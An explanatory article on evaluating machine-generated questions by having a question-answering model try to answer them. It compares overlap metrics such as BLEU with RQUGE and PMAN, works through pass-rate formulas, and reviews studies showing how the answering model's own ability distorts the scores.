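# Scoring generated questions with a question-answering model, and how the model's own ability limits the score

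## What it means to score a question by trying to answer it

In question generation, a program called the generator writes a question about a passage. Usually a person or another program first picks an answer, called the reference answer, from the passage, and the generator has to write a question that this answer fits. In a simple example from Nema and Khapra (2018), *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*, a sentence dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1648, the reference answer is "1648", and one possible question is "In which year was the Peace of Westphalia established?"

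Teachers want such questions for quizzes because regular classroom practice needs more of them than anyone has time to write, but the results are uneven. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 fourth-year medical students took a test that mixed AI-written and human-written multiple-choice questions. Fifty-six percent of the AI-written questions fell below the accepted threshold for telling stronger students from weaker ones, compared with 26% of the human-written questions.

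Developers also use generated questions as training data. In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) took problems that a small search model kept getting wrong and had a larger model write new questions from the same documents. They then trained the small model on the new questions that proved solvable, and its results improved on all four benchmarks they tried.

A third use is building test sets for language models. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that turns a user's own documents into a test. The tool recreated seven subjects of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, for less than $15 in computing costs. Human raters checked about 2,000 of its questions and judged roughly 85% valid. In *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), one model writes a question around a fact chosen from a wiki about the game Minecraft, and a second model checks whether the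 wiki passages returned by a search contain the information needed to answer it.

At this scale nobody can read every question, so developers need an automatic way to tell the good ones from the bad.

### Why comparing the wording fails

For years the usual method was to compare each generated question with one that a person had written for the same passage and answer. In *Learning to Ask*, Du, Shao and Cardie (2017) scored the questions from their early neural system with a software package first written for image captions. Its best-known measure is BLEU, which counts the tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) that the two questions share. BLEU calculates the share of single tokens in the generated question that also occur in the human-written one, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for questions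 that are too short.

Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *RQUGE*, show how badly this can go. Their passage places some of the best medical facilities in Poland and East-Central Europe in Warsaw, and adds that the city is home to the Children's Memorial Health Institute. The reference answer is "Warsaw", and the human-written question is "Where are some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe located?" Three generated questions received these scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

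| Generated question | BLEU | BERTScore | RQUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Children's Memorial Health Institute located? | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| In which city of Poland, can the best medical equipments be found? | 0.12 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Where are some of the best medical facilities in West-Central Europe located? | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.0 |

Warsaw is the right answer to the first two questions. The third asks about a region that the passage does not mention, and it gets by far the highest BLEU score. The arithmetic is easy to redo. If hyphens and the question mark count as tokens, the third question and the human-written one have 15 tokens each and differ in a single one, "West" for "East". That leaves 14 of 15 single tokens matching, 12 of 14 pairs, 10 of 13 triples and 8 of 12 runs of four:

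(14/15 × 12/14 × 10/13 × 8/12)^(1/4) ≈ 0.80

The only token that differs ruins the question, but BLEU cannot give it more weight than the others. BERTScore, which compares tokens by numerical representations of their meaning instead of their spelling, does no better here. RQUGE, in the last column, uses a model to answer each question and then scores how well the answer matches "Warsaw".

One response is to supply more human-style questions for comparison. Oh, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, had language models paraphrase the human-written question up to 20 times and kept the best match. This corrects some absurd scores. "What is the definition of sustainable energy?" had a BLEU score of 0.00 against "What does it mean if energy is sustainable?", but scored 1.00 once the paraphrases included the same wording. But paraphrases all express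 the same question, so they don't help with the one about the Children's Memorial Health Institute, whose answer is also Warsaw but depends on a different fact in the passage. Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *QAScore*, attribute the difficulty to the task being "one-to-many", meaning that a passage and an answer allow many good questions, and a generator may write one that nobody listed.

### An early attempt to add answerability

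Nema and Khapra were among the first to test whether overlap scores reflect how usable a question is. Their opening example concerns the question "Who was the director of Titanic?" Most people can answer the fragment "director of Titanic?", but a version of BLEU that counts runs of up to three tokens gives it 36.8 out of 100. The same metric gives 81.9 to "Who was the director of?", which nobody can answer.

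For their experiment they took 1,000 questions from each of three collections, one about Wikipedia passages, one about a film database and one about images. They damaged the questions by deleting function words such as "the" and "of", deleting names, deleting other content words, or swapping the question word. Two people then rated each damaged question from 1 to 5 for whether it still held enough information to be answered. The raters agreed fairly well, with Cohen's kappas from 0.63 to 0.81. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance.

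BLEU, by contrast, was almost unrelated to the human ratings. This kind of relationship is usually measured by Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A value of 1 means that they rise together exactly along a line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly along a line as the other rises. The correlation between four-token BLEU and the human ratings was 0.07 for the Wikipedia questions, −0.02 for the film questions and −0.09 for the image questions.

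Their remedy was to sort the words of a question into names, other content words, question words and function words, and to count matches with the human-written question separately for each kind. Each kind gets a weight, learned from a few hundred human ratings. The weighted precision (how much of the generated question has a match) and the weighted recall (how much of the human-written question was recovered) combine into an answerability score through their harmonic mean. A second learned weight, δ, mixes this with BLEU:

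Q-BLEU = δ × answerability + (1 − δ) × BLEU

The correlations rose to 0.23, 0.83 and 0.37. The learned weights also make sense. Names get more than half the weight in the film questions, where a question can't be answered if it omits the film or actor, and very little in the image questions.

Nema and Khapra also trained question-answering models on the damaged questions to see which kinds of damage hurt performance. On the film data, a model trained on questions without function words scored 75.6, close to the 76.5 from intact questions, while one trained on questions without names scored only 18.0. Q-BLEU had ranked these two sets in the right order, unlike BLEU. On the Wikipedia data, however, Q-BLEU gave its lowest score to the questions without names, even though they produced the best model of all the damaged sets.

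The gains have not carried over well to questions written by generators. On a benchmark of such questions, *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with human ratings of answerability of 0.08 for BLEU and 0.11 for Q-BLEU. A likely reason is that Nema and Khapra learned their weights on questions with words missing. Modern generators seldom leave out words like the name of the film, and their bad questions tend to be complete and fluent but wrong, like the one about West-Central Europe.

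"Answerable" also has two meanings here. Nema and Khapra deliberately hid the source from their raters, so a question was answerable if it was complete in itself, as the West-Central Europe question is. Later work, and the rest of this subject, uses a stricter meaning that requires the question to have a definite answer in the given text. Comparing two questions cannot show whether such an answer exists, because the comparison does not use the text.

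### The basic inference

The alternative is to give the question and the passage to a reader who has not seen the reference answer. If a competent reader gives the intended answer, the question is probably sound, meaning that a careful human would accept it as answerable by the reference answer. If the reader gives another answer or none, the question is probably broken. Nema and Khapra mention a 2017 system by Yuan and colleagues that fed its questions to a question-answering model and used the model's performance as a sign of their quality. RQUGE turned this idea into a general metric. The answering model is the judge, and the pass rate is the share of questions on which its answer matches the reference answer. Question answering can also score text instead of questions. *EXAM* (Sander and Dietz, 2021) keeps a set of exam questions fixed and scores a generated article by how many of them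 a question-answering system can answer from it.

The approach needs only the passage and the reference answer, which the generator often had from the start, so no one has to write a question for comparison. It also scores all good questions alike, regardless of which fact they start from or how they are worded.

A pass covers only part of what makes a question good, as a passage in *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows. In this benchmark, three people rated 3,000 questions from 1 to 3 on several qualities. The passage is about printing under the Mongols, and it mentions that one of the first printed works they sponsored was a Taoist text bearing the name of Töregene Khatun, the wife of Ögedei. The reference answer is "Töregene Khatun".

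- One generator asked which Mongol ruler's name was inscribed on one of these first printed works. The question is fluent, and the raters gave it full marks for that. But the passage presents Töregene as Ögedei's wife and names no ruler whose name the work carried, so the question has no definite answer there. It fails on answerability, with an average of 1.33.
- Suppose another generator had asked, "Whose wife was Töregene Khatun?" The passage answers this without any doubt, and the answer is Ögedei. The question is answerable but lacks answer consistency, which means that its answer is not the reference answer.
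- A third question, again a real one, was "Who was the name of Ögedei's wife?" The raters gave it full marks for both answerability and answer consistency and took something off for fluency. Any competent reader will reply "Töregene Khatun", so it passes just as the well-formed "Who was Ögedei's wife?" does.

Trying to answer a question therefore tests answerability and answer consistency together. It doesn't test most other aspects of quality, such as whether the question is well worded or worth asking. That is a serious omission for a quiz, but it may matter less for training data, since the film questions still trained a good model after losing their function words.

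The two faults the test looks for are common. In a pilot sample of 100 generated questions, Fu and colleagues found 42 with some error. Nearly half of these did not match the intended answer, and about a fifth asked for information that the passage did not contain. People can recognise both faults with fair reliability if they take some care. Krippendorff's alpha among the three raters was at first only 0.35 for answerability and 0.56 for answer consistency, but rose to 0.66 and 0.80 after they reviewed their disagreements. Any automatic score that aims to match human ratings has to be judged against such levels of human agreement.

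### The hidden premise

The inference depends on the judge being competent. Suppose a generator writes 100 questions, all of them sound. One judge answers 95 as intended and a weaker one answers 70. The pass rate drops by 25 points, although the questions are the same. A developer who saw only the second figure might conclude that 30% of the generator's questions are flawed. Mohammadshahi and colleagues list their metric's need for a strong question-answering model as a limitation. They had tested the metric only on English data, and note that other languages would require a different model.

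A more able model does not fully solve the problem, because a reader can also fill in what a question lacks. Nema and Khapra found that human raters did this when they could see the source. Someone looking at a picture of a cat drinking milk can easily answer "What is the drinking?" and will mark it as answerable. Nema and Khapra therefore hid the source from their raters, but a metric that relies on the judge reading the text cannot do this.

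Exam designers have long used many test-takers to separate the quality of a question from the ability of the person answering it. In the medical test described above, each question had at least 152 responses, so the researchers could check whether stronger students did better on it than weaker ones. On three of the AI-written questions, the weaker students did better, which points to a fault in the question, since a lack of knowledge would hurt the weaker students more. A metric with a single judge has only one test-taker, so when the judge answers wrongly, researchers cannot tell from the result alone whether the question or the judge was at fault.

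## Running the metric step by step

Turning this inference into a number takes five steps. A developer fixes the text and the reference answer, hides the reference answer, has the judge answer the generated question from the text, compares the two answers, and averages the results over all questions. Choices at each step can change the score drastically. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, checked one model's answers to HotpotQA, a collection of questions that people wrote about pairs of Wikipedia articles. They counted 7% of the answers as correct when they required the same wording as the reference answer, and about 85% when a language model compared the answers.

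### Fixing and hiding the reference answer

The judge should read the same text as the question's eventual readers, which may be longer than the text the generator used. In *AnswerQuest*, Roemmele, Sidhpura and colleagues (2021) gave their generators a single sentence with the answer marked in it, but gave the judge the whole paragraph. A question like "When did he die?" may have one answer in its own sentence and several in the paragraph, so the judge can detect the ambiguity only by reading the longer text. If the text is too long for the judge, a search program has to pick out the relevant parts first.

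In many question collections, people have already marked the answers. For a new text, a program can propose them; Roemmele and colleagues used names and grammatical phrases. A language model can also write the question and its answer together, but if that answer is wrong, a sound question will fail. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), which uses generated questions to check translations, describes a way to avoid this in which the question-answering model answers each question from a trusted text and its answer replaces the original. This works for checking translations, but a test of the questions themselves would then compare the question-answering model with itself, and a question that asks for the wrong thing would pass.

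Some designs have no reference answer. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model answered each question from a Wikipedia paragraph, and GPT-4o rated the answer from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76 on a sample of 300. This design tests answerability but not answer consistency, so "Whose wife was Töregene Khatun?" would score well even if the generator was supposed to write a question whose answer is Töregene.

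Without a reference answer, a rating model can also reward an answer that has nothing to do with the text. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a contest that deliberately paired some questions with the wrong texts. One question, about how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin, came with a text about a political party's election committee. A competing model ignored the text and answered from general knowledge. The rating model, Gemma 3, gave this answer 95 points out of 100, although the rules required answers based on the text.

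Hiding the reference answer can take more than leaving it out of the prompt. For *KLEAR* (2026), a project on testing language models in Korean, researchers had GPT-5.4 write out the reasoning behind exam questions while it could see the correct option. To test whether the reasoning was enough to reach the answer, they deleted 218 statements of the final answer from the reasoning for 150 questions and had GPT-5.4 answer again. It got all 150 right. With only the question and the options it got 118 right, so it needed the reasoning for just 32 of them. A generated question can also give away its own answer. Any judge will pass "In which year was the 1648 Peace of Westphalia established?", so it makes sense to search each question for the reference answer before scoring it.

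### Letting the judge answer

An extractive judge copies a span (a run of consecutive words) from the text, while a generative judge writes its own answer. Roemmele and colleagues used an extractive judge, built on the language model BERT, that predicts where in the text the answer starts and ends. An extractive judge cannot bring in facts from outside the text, and its answers are easy to compare with a reference answer that also comes from the text. But it cannot count or calculate, and it cannot answer "yes" or "no" unless that word appears in the text.

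The judge's size is a separate choice. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* argues that writing varied and meaningful questions may take a large model, but a smaller one could be enough for the narrower task of finding an answer in a text. A smaller judge costs less to run, but every sound question it answers incorrectly lowers the generator's score.

The developer also has to decide whether the judge may decline to answer. *PeerQA* (2025), a collection of questions from peer reviews of scientific papers, tested whether models could recognise unanswerable questions by telling them to answer if the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to write "No Answer". It left out this instruction when it required an answer to every question.

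When a model judges generated questions, it is usually worth letting it decline to answer. In the earlier question about which Mongol ruler's name was inscribed on an early printed work, a judge that has to name somebody will probably name Töregene Khatun, since hers is the name on the work, and the broken question will pass. A judge that can decline might do so, because the passage doesn't call her a ruler. But a cautious judge will also decline some sound questions. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember what they learn about their users, scores each refusal as 0, includes it in the total number of questions, and reports the share of refusals separately. The same method suits this metric.

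Most developers run the judge only once on each question. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to 0 so that a second run would give much the same answer. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can hide ambiguity. If a question has three defensible answers and the judge happens to give the intended one, the question passes.

Using several judges can reveal such cases. In *CS-54k*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models from different companies answer each of about 100,000 questions generated from AI research papers. A fourth model removed questions with strongly conflicting answers, which were treated as a sign of ambiguity, and questions that drew only generic answers. About 54,000 remained, and experts accepted 92.2% of a sample of 160. The agreement check alone doesn't explain this result, because an earlier filter had already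 removed about 500,000 weaker questions.

*SciLENS* (2026), which uses generated questions to train research agents, is stricter. For each question, a program draws four models at random from a pool of twenty, and the question is kept only if all four judge its answer to be correct and unique. Suppose that each model accepts 90% of sound questions and 30% of broken ones, and that their errors are independent. All four will accept 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the sound questions and 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of the broken ones. In practice, models share some of their errors, so both figures would be higher. This filter works well for collecting training data, since losing a question does little harm. It would be misleading as a measure of the generator, because about a third of the sound questions would count as failures.

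Some methods judge whether a question is answerable without trying to answer it. *DecomposeRL* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether the document alone fully answers the question, and to output 0 if unsure. *AURA-QG* (K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) splits the document into sentences and lists, and uses a small model to score how well each piece fits the question. The question counts as answerable if the best piece scores above 2.5. When people chose between two sets of questions for the same passage, this measure scored their preferred set higher in 17 of 24 cases. These methods don't need a reference answer, but they also don't show what the answer would be. The question about medical facilities in West-Central Europe would probably pass the AURA-QG test, since it matches a sentence in its passage almost word for word.

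### Comparing the two answers

Two simple measures, exact match and token F1, go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the judge's answer is then identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens, regardless of their order:

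precision = shared tokens / tokens in the judge's answer

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

An example from Ho and colleagues shows how a correct answer can score badly. The question asks why the director of a certain film died, and the reference answer is "stroke". A model answered, "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke." Exact match is 0. Without the "a", the answer has eight tokens, and one of them is "stroke". Precision is therefore 1/8 and recall is 1, which gives

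F1 = 2 × 1/8 × 1 / (1/8 + 1) ≈ 0.22

A wrong answer can score higher. Another question in the same study asks when the takeover of the town of Enniscorthy ended, and the reference answer is "30 April". If a model answered "27 April", the date the takeover began, it would share one of two tokens with the reference answer and score 0.50.

Even careful human readers lose points in this way. *SQuAD* collected at least three people's answers to each question and scored one person's answers against the others'. Exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough", rather than real disagreements. So a developer who used exact match could see a pass rate of only 77%, even with good questions and a human judge.

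The alternative is to have a language model decide whether the two answers agree. Ho and colleagues tested this on 161 questions from four collections. Eight models answered each question, and the researchers marked all 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect. They then calculated how closely each method of comparison followed these human verdicts:

| Method of comparison | Average correlation with human verdicts |
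|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, with a cut-off at 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, without the passage | 0.91 |

Changing the F1 cut-off helped little, and the best value the researchers tried gave 0.45. Leaving the passage out of the prompt improved the results of all three language models. The researchers suspect that comparing two short answers is so simple that extra material only makes it harder.

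The figure for exact match is probably too low. In the wider study, one model's answers matched exactly 61% of the time on one collection and 34% on another, but none of its answers in the human-rated sample did. The sample therefore seems to over-represent answers that exact match rejects. The practical conclusion still holds, because a pass rate depends on getting those answers right too.

Language models also judge some kinds of answers poorly. For answers that name someone's job, Qwen's correlation with the human verdicts was only 0.35. When the question was which profession two people shared and the reference answer was "actor", Qwen accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human rater did not. The researchers found little sign that models favour their own answers, so the same model can answer the questions and compare the answers. They apply exact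 match first and use the language model only for answers that fail it.

For *DyadMem*, GPT-5-mini compares the answers under an explicit rule. It may accept a paraphrase, but names, dates and quantities must agree, which would rule out the wrong date for Enniscorthy. Token F1 is only a fallback for when the model's verdict is unreadable. On one part of the test, models from Google and Anthropic rescore the same answers, which can show how much the result depends on which model compares them.

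### Two complete designs

RQUGE, the metric by Mohammadshahi and colleagues, combines two models that already existed. In their notation, D is the text, q_c is the generated question and a_r is the reference answer. The judge produces its own answer, a_c, and a second model, the scorer, turns the comparison into a score, κ:

a_c = QA(q_c, D)

κ = S(q_c, a_c, a_r, D)

The judge is UnifiedQAv2, a model trained on 20 question-answering datasets. It receives only the question and the text. The scorer is a version of the language model RoBERTa, trained on human ratings of how well a candidate answer agrees with a reference answer. It reads the question, the reference answer, the judge's answer and the text as one sequence, and its last layer outputs a score from 1 to 5.

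In one of Mohammadshahi and colleagues' examples, the passage describes how William of Normandy killed King Harold II at the Battle of Hastings in 1066. The human-written question was "Where did Harold II die?" A generator's first choice, "When was King Harold II killed?", scored 1.98 because its answer is a date. Another candidate, "Where did Duke William II of Normandy kill King Harold II?", scored 5.00.

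The graded score can give partial credit when the judge's answer is close, but it is harder to interpret than a pass or fail result. Wang, Funakoshi and Okumura (2023), in *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation*, object that it mixes answerability with fluency and relevance, so a developer cannot tell what caused a low score. They also note that the scorer needs suitable training data for each new language and subject area.

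The PMAN metric uses a single prompt and no extra training. The prompt contains the passage, the question and the reference answer, along with instructions for a language model to answer the question itself, compare its answer with the reference answer, and respond "YES" if the reference answer is correct or "NO" if it is not. The score is the percentage of questions that receive a YES. The temperature starts at 0, and the program raises it and tries again only if the response contains neither word.

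Yes/no questions were one reason for this design. They make up about 6% of HotpotQA, and their answers seldom appear in the passage, so an extractive model usually has no span to copy. Wang and colleagues say RQUGE's question-answering model has this limitation. That model, UnifiedQAv2, generates its answers and could write "yes", but Mohammadshahi and colleagues treat its output as a span and built the scorer to compare spans. In PMAN, the model works out its own "yes" or "no" and compares it with the reference answer, as it does for other questions. The model still needs to be capable, since GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes than GPT-4 on these questions, and even a guess will be right about half the time.

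PMAN's hiding step is weak because the reference answer is already in the prompt when the model writes its own, and the only safeguard is an instruction to answer before judging. Knowing the expected answer could lead the model to read a vague question in the intended way. A safer version would use two requests, one to answer the question from the text and another to compare the answers. It would take a little more compute and still handle yes/no questions.

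Wang and colleagues used PMAN, with GPT-4 as the judge, to score 100 questions from each of four generators. Three older systems scored 42, 41 and 76, and a generator based on GPT-4 scored 97, though it had the lowest four-token BLEU score. The researchers also read the GPT-4 generator's 100 questions and rated 97 as answerable, which eases the concern that GPT-4 was grading its own questions.

### From four questions to a pass rate

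One passage in that experiment describes Heinrich Marschner as the most important composer of German opera between Weber and Wagner, and Carl Maria von Weber as "one of the first significant composers of the Romantic school". The reference answer is "Romantic". The table shows each generator's question, with the first and last worded more simply than the originals. It also shows an invented but plausible reply to each question from a judge that can decline to answer. The last column gives a language model's verdict on whether the reply and the reference answer match in meaning.

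| Generated question | Judge's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which school of music did Weber, a major German composer from before Marschner's time, belong to? | The Romantic school | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| heinrich marschner and carl maria von weber both were composers of what school? | Romantic | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| what genre did both heinrich marschner and karl von weber share ? | German opera | 0 | 0.00 | No |
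| marschner was the top german opera composer between weber and another german who was among the first major composers of what school? | No answer | 0 | 0.00 | No |

Comparing the answers by meaning gives a pass rate of 2/4, or 50%. Exact match gives 25%, because "The Romantic school" has an extra word, and the average F1 is 0.42. The pass rate also depends on how the developer treats the refusal. Dropping the last question from the total would raise the rate to 2/3, or 67%. If the judge had to answer, it would probably go by the final words of that muddled question and answer "Romantic", raising the rate to 75%.

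Unusable replies raise the same problem. When Wang and colleagues tried Llama 2 as PMAN's judge on 100 yes/no questions, it gave a valid verdict on only 48, even after repeated attempts, so a percentage calculated from those verdicts leaves out the other 52 questions.

A careful reader might also dispute the second question's pass, because the question assumes that Marschner belonged to the same school as Weber and the passage does not say so.

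### Human-written questions as a baseline

A pass rate of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how the same judge does on good questions. Roemmele and colleagues therefore gave their judge human-written questions as well. They had trained three generators for questions about Wikipedia and news articles. One learned from human-written questions, one from about 1.5 million questions that a rule-based program had produced, and one from the rule-based questions first and the human-written ones afterwards. Every generated question had a human-written counterpart for the same sentence and the same reference answer. In a separate test on 175 of these sentences, people marked the answer to each question in the paragraph, if they could find one:

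| Source of the questions | Judge's average F1 | Share for which people marked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on human-written questions | 0.354 | 0.225 |
| Generator trained on rule-based questions | 0.503 | 0.381 |
| Generator trained on both | 0.551 | 0.399 |
| Human writers | 0.718 | 0.793 |

The best generator scored 0.551, about 77% of the 0.718 that human-written questions scored. Its score doesn't necessarily mean that nearly half of its questions were bad. Of the 0.45 it lost, 0.28 would have been lost with human-written questions too, because of the judge's mistakes, the strictness of the comparison and some flawed human questions.

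Even that overstates the generator's quality. People found the intended answer for 79% of the human-written questions but only 40% of the best generator's, about half as many. Part of the difference between this result and the metric's comes from the scoring, since F1 gives partial credit and the human test did not. The baseline corrects for the judge's general ability, but not for broken questions that the judge still answers as intended.

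The baseline questions should resemble the generated ones in everything except who wrote them. Roemmele and colleagues did this well by using the same texts and reference answers for both. However, they had trained the judge on human-written questions from the same two collections, which may have made the human-written questions easier for it. Zhang and colleagues also scored human-written questions, but took them from HotpotQA, whose question writers were asked to draw on several pieces of evidence. Their generators worked from other Wikipedia paragraphs and had no such requirement, so a difference in scores could come from the texts or the type of question rather than the writer's skill.

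## When the judge fails a question: broken question or weak judge

The judge can fail a sound question by answering it wrong (a false failure) or pass a broken one by still giving the intended answer (a false pass). A short formula shows how much these errors affect the pass rate.

### How the judge's errors enter the score

Let g be the share of a generator's questions that are sound, s the share of sound questions that the judge passes, and f the share of broken questions that it passes. Out of N questions, gN are sound, and the judge passes s × gN of them. The remaining (1 − g)N are broken, and the judge passes f × (1 − g)N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

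pass rate = g·s + (1 − g)·f

With a perfect judge, s is 1, f is 0 and the pass rate equals g. Real judges fall short of this, and not only because they misread questions. For example, if the developer compares answers by exact match, s drops even when the judge has understood every question.

The same formula can be written with g in one place:

pass rate = f + g·(s − f)

The score rises linearly with the share of sound questions, from f when every question is broken to s when every question is sound. An increase in that share therefore raises the score by s − f times the increase.

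Wang and colleagues measured both rates for PMAN, their single-prompt metric. They took 100 HotpotQA passages with yes/no questions and kept the original question and answer for half. For the other half, they swapped in a question and answer from a different passage, so a good judge should reject these pairs. They did the same with 100 questions of other kinds, and also tried each model without the instruction to answer the question before judging it.

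| Judge | s, yes/no | f, yes/no | s, other | f, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering first | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, judging directly | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, answering first | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, judging directly | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, answering first | – | – | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2, judging directly | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

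(The dashes mark the test in which Llama 2 gave too few valid verdicts.)

These are old models, but their published error rates make it possible to calculate what a developer would see. Suppose that a generator of yes/no questions improves until 90% of its questions are sound, up from 50%. With GPT-3.5 answering first, the pass rate starts at 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.61 and ends at 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.73. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives a much larger rise:

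| Share of sound questions | Pass rate with GPT-3.5 | Pass rate with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 51% |
| 70% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 73% | 84% |

An improvement of 40 points shows up as 12 points with the weaker judge and 33 with the stronger one. The weaker judge scores the bad generator too high and the good one too low, so it is not simply stricter. The two judges agree at 70%, so agreement on a single generator doesn't show that they are equally good.

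A developer could make up for a weak judge by generating more questions. The number needed to detect a given improvement grows with the inverse square of s − f, which is 0.30 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 would need about (0.82/0.30)² ≈ 7.5 times as many questions. Without the instruction to answer first, GPT-3.5 accepted only one of the 50 sound yes/no questions, and its pass rate would be between 1% and 2% for both the bad generator and the good one.

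The two rates also depend on the type of question and the kind of fault. GPT-3.5 could barely tell sound yes/no questions from broken ones, but its s − f was 0.78 on other questions. A question about a different passage is easy to reject, but generators usually make subtler mistakes. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 questions written by generators, it passed 97% to 98% of the sound ones and 21% to 24% of the broken ones. In the half without yes/no questions, 48 of the 100 questions were sound, but GPT-4 passed 58.

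Small samples add further uncertainty. GPT-4's value of 0.10 means it passed 5 of 50 broken questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

### How a better generator can score lower

If s and f are the same for two generators, and s is larger than f, the generator with more sound questions will score higher on average. This may not hold if one generator writes harder questions.

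Take two invented generators. Generator A writes 80% sound questions, all of them easy. Generator B writes 90% sound questions, but half of these are hard. The judge passes 95% of easy sound questions, 50% of hard sound questions and 10% of broken ones. The scores are

A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

B: 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.66

Generator B writes half as many broken questions as A but scores 12 points lower. For B to score higher than A, the judge would have to correctly answer more than 76% of the hard but sound questions. The error comes from the judge's limited ability, so generating more questions won't reduce it.

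One precaution is to sort the questions by kind and look at each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a similar idea in a statistical method that includes a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, which correspond to s and f, in its estimate and lets them differ between regions of the data. The groups need to be based on something other than the judge's own results, such as how many sentences a reader has to combine to find the answer, because labelling every failed question as hard would put most of the broken questions in that group too.

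A human-written baseline can be misleading in the same way. If the human writers had written only easy questions, the judge would have passed 95% of them, and generator B's 66% would look far worse than it should.

### What a single failure means

How developers should handle a particular failed question depends on how many of the failures are false.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, 100 of them broken, and the judge correctly fails 95 of the broken ones. If the judge solves 80% of the 900 sound questions, it wrongly fails the other 180. Only 95 of the 275 failed questions, about 35%, are then broken. A judge that solves 98% of the sound questions wrongly fails only 18, so about 84% of the questions it fails are broken.

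In general,

share of failures that are broken = (1 − g)(1 − f) / [(1 − g)(1 − f) + g(1 − s)]

Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. If a disease is rare, even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms, and broken questions become rare as generators improve. If half of a generator's questions are broken, about 83% of the questions the weaker judge fails would in fact be broken. If only 2% are broken, that share would be just 49%, even for the stronger judge. A judge that was good enough for an early version of a generator may therefore be of little use for finding faults in a later one.

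### Evidence that the judge's competence matters

The calculations so far assume that judges differ in how many sound questions they pass. Several studies show how a model's own ability affects its verdicts, though most concern judging answers rather than generated questions.

The most direct evidence comes from RQUGE. Mohammadshahi and colleagues had three volunteers rate 600 generated questions, 200 from each of three collections. When rating answerability, the volunteers considered whether the question was complete and whether it fitted the reference answer. The metric's judge, UnifiedQAv2, was trained on two of the collections but not on the third, MS MARCO. The table shows how closely RQUGE's scores followed the human ratings, with BERTScore for comparison. Spearman correlation works like Pearson correlation but uses only the order of the scores.

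| Collection | In the judge's training data? | RQUGE, Pearson | RQUGE, Spearman | BERTScore, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| MS MARCO | No | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

RQUGE's Pearson correlation was much lower on MS MARCO, the unfamiliar collection, than on SQuAD. But the MS MARCO answers were also long, at 13 tokens on average, and long answers are harder to produce and to compare. BERTScore did worse on MS MARCO too, although it has no judge that unfamiliar material could affect. The gap between the collections also almost disappears with Spearman correlation, so a few very bad questions with very low scores may account for much of the high Pearson correlation on SQuAD. The results are consistent with a judge doing worse on unfamiliar material, but they don't show whether the drop comes from that or from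 other differences between the collections.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, isolated the effect of the judge's competence much better. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the same answers. Because the experts had also marked the graders' own answers, the researchers could compare how well each model graded answers to questions it had solved and to questions it had not.

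The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model's grades and the experts'. In the last column, the model could see a correct answer written by a person.

| Grading model | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer | Could not answer, but saw a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
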